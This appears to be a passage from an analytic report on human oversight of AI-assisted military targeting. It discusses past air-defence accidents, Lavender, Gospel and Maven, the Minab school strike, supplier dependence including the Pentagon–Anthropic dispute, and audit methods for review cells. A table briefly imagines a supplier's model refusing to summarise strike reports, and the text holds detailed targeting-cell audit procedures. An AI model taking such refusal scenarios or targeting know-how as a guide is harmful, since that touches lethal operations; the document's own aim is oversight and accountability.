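The captain of the Vincennes, not an automated system, made the decision to fire. The poor display contributed to the crew's false report that the airliner was descending, but the organisation of the crew also mattered. The official investigation described "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expected an attack unconsciously fitted what they saw to that expectation. Someone in the control room suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain acknowledged the suggestion, but nobody made the others stop and compare their reports with the screens. The captain had the authority to refuse and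 some minutes to think, but relied on false information that several people in the room appeared to confirm.

A simpler American warship nearby, the frigate USS Sides, tracked the same airliner. The ship's captain later wrote that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat. A crew with less advanced equipment could therefore reach the right conclusion about the aircraft, though the Sides was not in a gun battle at the time.

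### Does organisation explain the difference?

The record doesn't establish that Aegis is safer than Patriot, so there may be no difference in safety for the Navy's organisation to explain. The Vincennes killed 290 people, compared with the three killed by Patriot in 2003. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, although both crew members survived. After an investigation, the Navy partly blamed a lack of training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier group. The Navy had decades of experience with Aegis by then, so a good approach to automation evidently has to be maintained on each ship.

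Comparing the two systems by their number of accidents is also unfair. In 2003 Patriot batteries operated under some of the busiest military airspace in the world and had to deal with ballistic missiles, while a ship in the open ocean may have few friendly aircraft nearby to mistake for an enemy. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked while it was ready to fire, which the public accounts do not give. The two systems also differ in their radars, software and typical targets, so even a lower accident rate for Aegis would not prove that training was the reason.

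Organisational problems explain individual accidents much better than they explain the difference between the two systems. The boards linked Patriot's failures to training, and the standby order failed because people at headquarters and in the battery had different ideas of what "ready" would do. A better display or a requirement for human approval would not have fixed either problem.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air-defence systems from several countries and accidents including the Vincennes and Patriot cases. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with a small but extremely difficult role, in which they must judge a machine's output within seconds, often without understanding how the machine produced it or having another source of information about the situation. Militaries have come to accept this role as normal human control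 without ever openly deciding that it is enough.

The 2003 incidents fit this argument well, but accidents are a poor sample for estimating how often human control fails. They leave out the times an operator noticed a false track and held fire, which seldom lead to an inquiry. Bode and Watts give good reason to doubt that a supervisor has meaningful control just because the post exists, but a force would also have to study near misses to find out how often supervisors succeed.

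### Integrators

Developers build a system, users work with it, and the people Müller and colleagues call integrators fit it into the organisation's existing equipment and procedures. The integrators' job includes noticing that headquarters, the crew and the manufacturer understand "ready" differently. Integrators may be project managers, engineers, lawyers or human factors specialists, and the same person can belong to more than one of these three groups.

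Integrators need to understand both senior officers, who seldom know how a model works, and developers, who often have no experience of military operations. Müller and colleagues cite an American planning tool from 2003 that let users enter their intentions in a rich but complicated way. The users kept asking for one simple way instead. An integrator who joined early could have told the developers that users wanted this, or explained to users what they would lose with the simpler version.

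Müller and colleagues give an example of what happens without integrators. American officials discussed a coming attack on Yemen in a Signal group chat and accidentally included a journalist. One official's phone had stored the journalist's number under someone else's name after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked, but no one was required to confirm who was in the group. A competent integrator would probably have objected to using ordinary phones for this at all, and the officials might well have ignored the objection.

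In the example cell, making sure the map of clinics stays current is an obvious job for an integrator. The supplier may assume that the force updates the map, while reviewers assume that updates arrive with the software. A clinic that opened yesterday could then be missing even though everyone has done their assigned job. An integrator would find out who learns about new clinics, get that person access to the map and test how long a correction takes to reach the screen.

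Rank can make an integrator's work very difficult. Integrators may be outside consultants whom a powerful user can overrule or dismiss, and Müller and colleagues warn that these consultants may therefore keep quiet about risks. Their work is also invisible when it goes well, so a manager looking for savings may see little reason to keep them after the system is delivered. A force could give an integrator the right to delay an update until a named officer has answered the integrator's objection in writing. This would make the objection harder to ignore, though it would not guarantee a good decision.

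*Integrators at war* is about decisions to start a war, for which there are few users and hardly any past cases to learn from. A targeting cell makes many more decisions and can learn from them faster. The paper offers historical examples and recommendations but doesn't compare projects with and without integrators. Its case that somebody must do this work is therefore stronger than its case for a separate profession to do it.

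### The AutoPractices toolkit

Bode also led the AutoPractices Project, which published the toolkit *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* in January 2026. The team at the University of Southern Denmark and its collaborators gathered suggestions from 49 people in technical, military, legal and other fields through surveys, interviews and workshops. In the toolkit, human agency includes the ability to foresee what a system will do and to decide and act in time. The toolkit applies this to everyone involved, including the officials who buy the system.

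It divides a system's life into nine stages, which can overlap. The table gives some of the main practices and, like the toolkit, combines the two stages of military use.

| Stage | Main practices |
|---|---|
| Before development | Set the system's purpose and limits; decide how much risk is acceptable |
| Research and development | Record gaps in the training data; design screens that help users notice errors |
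| Procurement | Keep the vendor's priorities from displacing the force's; ask users how much they need to intervene |
| Testing | Use independent audits; involve lawyers, ethicists and operators |
| Education and training | Practise cross-checking the system, including when it fails |
| Political and strategic considerations | Consider the risk of escalation and whether AI suits the task at all |
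| Operational command and tactical use | Stay within the planned conditions; be able to slow, override or switch off the system; keep records |
| Review, reuse or retirement | Compare results with the original limits; tell decision-makers and developers |

Eleven of the toolkit's 54 practices belong to the first stage, before anyone builds anything. The participants thought that early choices limit what people can do later, and that senior commanders may have less influence than they believe. In the Patriot case, for example, a commander could put the launchers on standby but could not quickly change how the software classified tracks.

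The AutoPractices Project acknowledges that many of these practices are old and that defence organisations already apply them to other equipment. The toolkit is useful as a checklist of things a project may have forgotten. It is weaker as evidence, because it records what 49 experts recommend and AutoPractices assumed from the start that human agency should be strengthened. Nobody compared forces that follow the practices with forces that don't. The toolkit also does not rank all 54 practices, so a small force that can adopt only ten has to choose them itself.

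### Suppliers as part of the allocation

One procurement practice is to avoid depending on a single supplier, because that supplier's decisions can change what a force's people and machines can do. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes five ways this can happen. The table applies them to the example cell, and the precautions combine the paper's suggestions with some obvious additions.

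| Supplier's influence | Illustrative effect on the cell | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | The model refuses to summarise reports about a strike | Agree on permitted uses and test for refusals before fielding |
| Updates | A new version makes different matching errors | Control when updates happen and keep the right to go back |
| Withdrawal | The supplier suspends the service or raises the price | Keep a second model and practise working without either |
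| Limited access to records | Nobody can reconstruct why an answer was missing | Keep the force's own logs of inputs, versions and answers |
| Habit | Reviewers stop asking questions the model handles badly | Train regularly with other tools |

Wei and Shu recommend that the state own the rules, logs and approval steps, and treat commercial models as replaceable parts within them. They propose a good test for buyers: whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. However, they are promoting their own architecture, report no experiments, and say little about the cost of replacing a model. Keeping a second model ready means paying to test it and train with it before it is needed.

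### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, over who should set such limits. In July 2025 the two had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted contracts to allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February.

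On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days, by 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the work was still under way.

The courts have disagreed. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and called the government's action retaliation. In a challenge to a parallel designation, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling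 gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

The Washington ruling settles, for now, whether the department could exclude the company, but not who should decide what a military AI model may do. In the Pentagon's favour, voters can hold a government responsible for how it fights, but not a supplier. A commander also cannot safely rely on software whose maker may object to a lawful mission. In Anthropic's favour, a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a company can ordinarily refuse to sell a product for a use it considers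 dangerous, leaving the customer to buy from someone else.

A targeting cell can handle a limit in a contract much more easily than a refusal in the middle of a shift, because planners who know in advance that a model is not allowed to run an autonomous weapon can give that task to other software or to a person. The dispute also shows that the customer can end the arrangement. Units that had built their work around Claude had to change models because of a disagreement they had no part in, and companies that supply the Pentagon may also be affected. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports lawyers' advice that contractors should assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products.

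### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command would bring suppliers and users closer together. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants it to "fuse procurement with operations" and to move money and decisions closer to front-line units. Operators, engineers and companies would adapt equipment together in short cycles. The command would have some of the powers of an armed service. Each service would set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

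These plans could solve some of the problems that Hegseth's predecessors had with Patriot. Crews who find that a system detects missiles that aren't there could tell its engineers directly, which would follow the principle of dealing with problems where they arise. The services are also creating career fields for robotics and autonomous systems. People who stay in them long enough could develop the expertise that Hawley and colleagues found lacking, and some could become good integrators.

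Putting buyers and users under one commander also has a risk, because an officer whose career depends on fielding drones quickly may not want to hear that a drone needs another three months of tests. The Pentagon has already cut its independent test office, and the published plans cover speed in much more detail than who could overrule the new command on safety. It would help if testers reported to someone else and could stop a system from reaching units, though this would slow some of the short cycles Hegseth wants.

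The command does not exist yet. Vincent reports that its planners intend to consult Congress about its powers by 31 December and to propose a commander by 7 January 2027. They say Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress passes no legislation. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the money to start the command depends on a budget bill that may not pass. A shortage of money could also affect the division of work if the command buys the drones first and postpones training.

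## Monitoring the division of roles in operations

A targeting cell can keep its original job descriptions and still stop working as intended. Reviewers get used to the software, experienced people leave, and an exception made for one busy night becomes normal. To notice this, a force has to compare each role on paper with what people actually do.

Suppose the example cell has been in use for six months. The legal reviewers approved it for at most 100 nominations per shift, but an offensive has pushed the number back up to 240. This requires a new legal review. An auditor also wants to know whether the cell's three reviewers still check targets or only approve them.

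### What to record

The table lists the records the auditor needs, with invented entries for the strike on the headquarters in the village.

| Record | Illustrative entry | What it helps the auditor find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine proposed | "Headquarters, 92% match", version 14, both reports from one sensor | Whether the software made the mistake |
| What the person saw | A picture 40 minutes old; the page listing the sensors stayed closed | Whether the reviewer could have known better |
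| Time spent | 55 seconds, with 31 nominations waiting | Whether a proper check was possible |
| Changes | Aim point moved 20 metres | What reviewers contribute apart from refusals |
| Refusals and overridden warnings | Commander dismissed "map out of date", reason "urgent" | Who used their authority, and why |
| Outcome | Building destroyed; the enemy's radio traffic continued | Whether the target was valid |
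| Civilian harm | Aid workers report four dead; the estimate was zero | Whether the estimate was any good |

The second record, of what the reviewer saw, is the easiest to get wrong. If the log stores only a link to the map, and someone later adds the missing clinic, the auditor will see a clinic that the reviewer never saw. The system therefore has to save the screen as it appeared during the review.

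Review times can also be misleading. A reviewer may leave a nomination open while doing something else, or approve one quickly because a colleague has already checked it. It is more reliable to compare the number of checks logged with the length of the shift. Three reviewers do not have time to check 240 nominations properly in one shift, so if the log records a full check for every one, some of the entries are false.

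### An approval rate of 99%

The auditor finds that the reviewers approve 99% of nominations, so they reject an average of 2.4 out of 240. Even if every rejection is correct, at least 21.6 of the shift's 24 invalid nominations get through, which is 90%. In general:

highest possible catch rate = share rejected ÷ share invalid = 1% ÷ 10% = 10%

The safety case promised a catch rate of at least 74%. That would take about 18 correct rejections per shift.

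The low number of rejections may have an innocent explanation. Analysts may now remove 20 of the 24 invalid nominations before the list reaches the reviewers, who would then see only 4 invalid ones among 220, so two rejections could mean they caught half. The software may have improved, or the log may count a nomination as approved when a reviewer first sent it back for a new picture. Chance is unlikely to explain the result for a whole shift. A reviewer who catches 74% of invalid nominations would still go through 20 nominations without rejecting any about a fifth of the time, but three such reviewers would almost never reject only two out of 240.

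To choose between these explanations, the auditor can draw 60 approved nominations at random and have someone else check them properly, which takes 15 hours. If the reviewers are missing 90% of the errors, about 9% of what they approve is invalid, and the sample should contain five or six invalid targets. The chance of it containing none would be about 1 in 300, so finding none would be good evidence that something else is removing the errors.

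The people who recheck the sample need newer pictures and other sources, because they would miss the same mistakes if they checked against the same outdated map. The commander should also not set a minimum number of refusals, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting targets at random.

### Lavender and Gospel

Armed forces rarely publish records like these, so outsiders have to rely on official statements, journalism based on unnamed sources, and inference.

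The best-known account of Israel's Lavender system comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army manually checked several hundred names, found that about 10% were wrong, and accepted this. They also said commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter.

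The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected harm.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a directive can require an examination that analysts do not carry out. Timestamps could settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published them. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of approvals within seconds. If the officers were right about both figures, and the sample represented the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. A 20-second check that a target is male would have caught hardly any of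 these errors, since male civilians would pass it.

The army has been more open about Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack. In November 2023 it said Gospel produced targets "at a fast pace" and the goal was for the machine's recommendation to match the human's identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said Gospel generated 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas the army used to produce about 50 a year in Gaza. Unnamed officers told +972 that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

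None of this gives an error rate for Gospel, or a review time, since the number of reviewers is unknown. Complete agreement between people and software is also an ambiguous goal, because an auditor could not tell whether both were right or the people had stopped checking.

### Maven

The main public claims about the US Maven Smart System concern speed and staffing. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes it as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes. In the exercises described earlier, about 20 people matched the output of a cell that had needed more than 2,000. If those figures are right, each target received about a hundredth of the staff time. Much of the time cut had probably been spent copying between spreadsheets, but some may have been spent checking, and a count of targets doesn't show how much of each was lost.

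Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one targeting officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. It also reported that the system recognised objects such as tanks correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and did much worse in snow. The recognition figures are too old to describe the current software.

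The United States used Maven in its 2026 war with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the software at a conference held by its maker, Palantir. He said it combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike, and generated courses of action. The Pentagon has published no figures on how often people rejected Maven's proposals.

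Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross is worried about the pace. He told Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that people are more inclined to trust automated systems when they are tired, stressed and under pressure to deliver quickly, as soldiers usually are. His concern is reasonable, but it is about human behaviour in general, and whether it applies to a particular strike depends on the evidence from that strike.

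### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported at least 168 deaths. The building had once been part of a naval base belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016. The school also had its own website.

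**US officials** have conceded little in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, testified that the attack "correlated" with American strikes and called the investigation complex because the school was on an active missile base. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in June, "I don't think it was us". He later said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. The Pentagon's findings were still secret in mid-October, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November elections.

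In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This does not mean the attackers knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as finding recklessness and calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". Civil society organisations cited by the mission considered outdated intelligence the most likely explanation. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

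Journalists citing unnamed sources have supplied most of the detail. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that a preliminary inquiry found that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that the intelligence needed rechecking, and that senior commanders ignored them for "expediency". The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

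It is still unproven whether AI chose the target. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Futurism reports that investigators were considering whether an AI model was to blame, and that officials called the strike "human error" regardless of what the inquiry found. Semafor's sources also blame people. But a verdict that doesn't depend on the findings is little help in preventing similar strikes.

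If CNN's sources are right, software gave a correct warning and people overrode it. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, and an audit that counted only refused nominations would miss it. The speed of targeting may still have contributed, since planners who can prepare more targets in a day have more old records to recheck. This inference is plausible, but no published finding establishes it.

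### Separating the causes

An investigator can distinguish between machine error, stale data, human error and bad policy by replaying the decision and changing one thing at a time. An investigator could use this method if the example cell had struck the clinic.

1. **Machine error.** Run the same software version on correct, current data. If it still nominates the clinic, the software is at fault.
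2. **Stale data.** Add the clinic to the map and change nothing else. If the nomination disappears, the old map was a cause.
3. **Human error.** Show the original screen to ten other trained reviewers and give them the same amount of time. If eight reject the target, the first reviewer probably made a mistake. If all ten approve it, blaming that reviewer is pointless.
4. **Bad policy.** Check whether everyone followed their orders. If they did and the clinic was still hit, the orders need to change.

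Several of these causes can be present at once. A current map, a longer check or a rule against striking on old data might each have saved the clinic, so assigning each cause a percentage of the blame makes no sense. The next table applies the same categories to Minab.

| Possible cause | Public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error | Investigators considered it | No public evidence that software chose the school |
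| Stale data | Databases reportedly still listed a military site; images show the fence | Good, though the Pentagon has not confirmed it |
| Human error | Reviewers reportedly missed a note and may not have compared old and new images | Unnamed sources |
| Bad policy | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings to save time | Unnamed sources; consistent with the UN finding of recklessness |

The second and third rows are closely connected. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. More reviewers would not have helped unless one of them looked at a new picture.

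A replay requires the original data, software version and screen, and someone has to order the analysis. Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* describes a three-stage assessment that normally follows a notable strike. The first two stages establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target, and in this case staff finished them within a week. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Three unnamed sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. An unnamed official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that delays arose because the failures went back years. Even if that is right, commanders who were still launching strikes could have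 used the information from those interviews.

### When nobody records the harm

An investigation usually starts because someone reports that civilians have died. Without such reports, a wrong strike can look like a success, because the missile hit the building it was aimed at.

In the example cell, 99% approval could mean that about 22 of 238 approved strikes (9%) are invalid. If the force learns of only one wrong strike in ten, it will count about two and calculate an error rate of 0.9%, well below the 3% that the safety case allows. The actual rate would be three times the limit, but nobody would have a reason to replay the other 20 invalid strikes.

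The record from Iran is heavily disputed. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions. Cooper denied that American munitions were involved in any of the 38 cases other than Minab, as Airwars notes in its record of one of them. The UN mission attributes a second strike, which killed 22 people in the city of Lamerd, to American missiles, and Central Command denies that too. Israel was also bombing Iran, so some of the denials may well be correct. Outsiders could test them by comparing the time, place and weapon fragments of each strike with both countries' strike logs, but those logs are secret.

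A force needs to consider reports from hospitals, journalists and groups such as Airwars, and record why it rejects any. It should also inspect some strikes that nobody has complained about, because families in a place with no phone signal are unlikely to file a report.

### When to change the roles

Before the cell starts work, the force should decide which events will change people's roles or stop the system, because during an offensive there will always be a reason to put off the decision for another week. The thresholds below are illustrative.

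| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| At least 5 of 60 sampled approvals are invalid | Return to 100 nominations per shift and sample again within a week |
| The typical check takes less than ten minutes | Add reviewers or cut nominations |
| Someone overrides a warning about old data near homes | Hold the strike until an officer outside the cell agrees |
| A credible report of civilian deaths arrives | Stop strikes that rely on the same data until someone has rechecked them |
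| The enemy uses new decoys, or an update changes the software materially | Have analysts match reports by hand until testers have run new trials |
| The logs for a shift are missing | Suspend the cell until recording works |
| The same kind of harm recurs after a correction, or nobody can explain it | Withdraw the system |

The first threshold is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and catching excess invalid approvals. A cell that keeps invalid approvals to the promised 3% would trigger a false alarm in about 3% of samples. A cell with 9% invalid approvals would trigger the alarm in about two-thirds of samples, so an auditor who samples every week would probably catch the problem within two weeks.

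Roles can also shift from people to the software. If the records show that most of the targets reviewers reject are valid, and that the software's own checks catch more errors than the reviewers do, the force may do better to move those reviewers to another task, such as looking for protected sites missing from the map.

After Minab, the US military had its software do more checking. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

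These changes address stale data, but Maven still cannot correct the official databases it draws on. They also do little about commanders who ignore warnings. If CNN's sources are right, the earlier system already had suitable alerts but lacked a rule to stop people in a hurry from dismissing them. Someone outside the command carrying out the strikes should have the power to enforce such a rule or suspend a system. In April, Central Command received the report on its own strike, and it was still holding it in July.

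Withdrawing a system also has drawbacks. The example cell would lose up to 216 valid nominations per shift, and some of those targets may be firing at friendly troops. The commander will find it much easier to switch the software off if the reviewers have kept up their practice at matching signals by hand.
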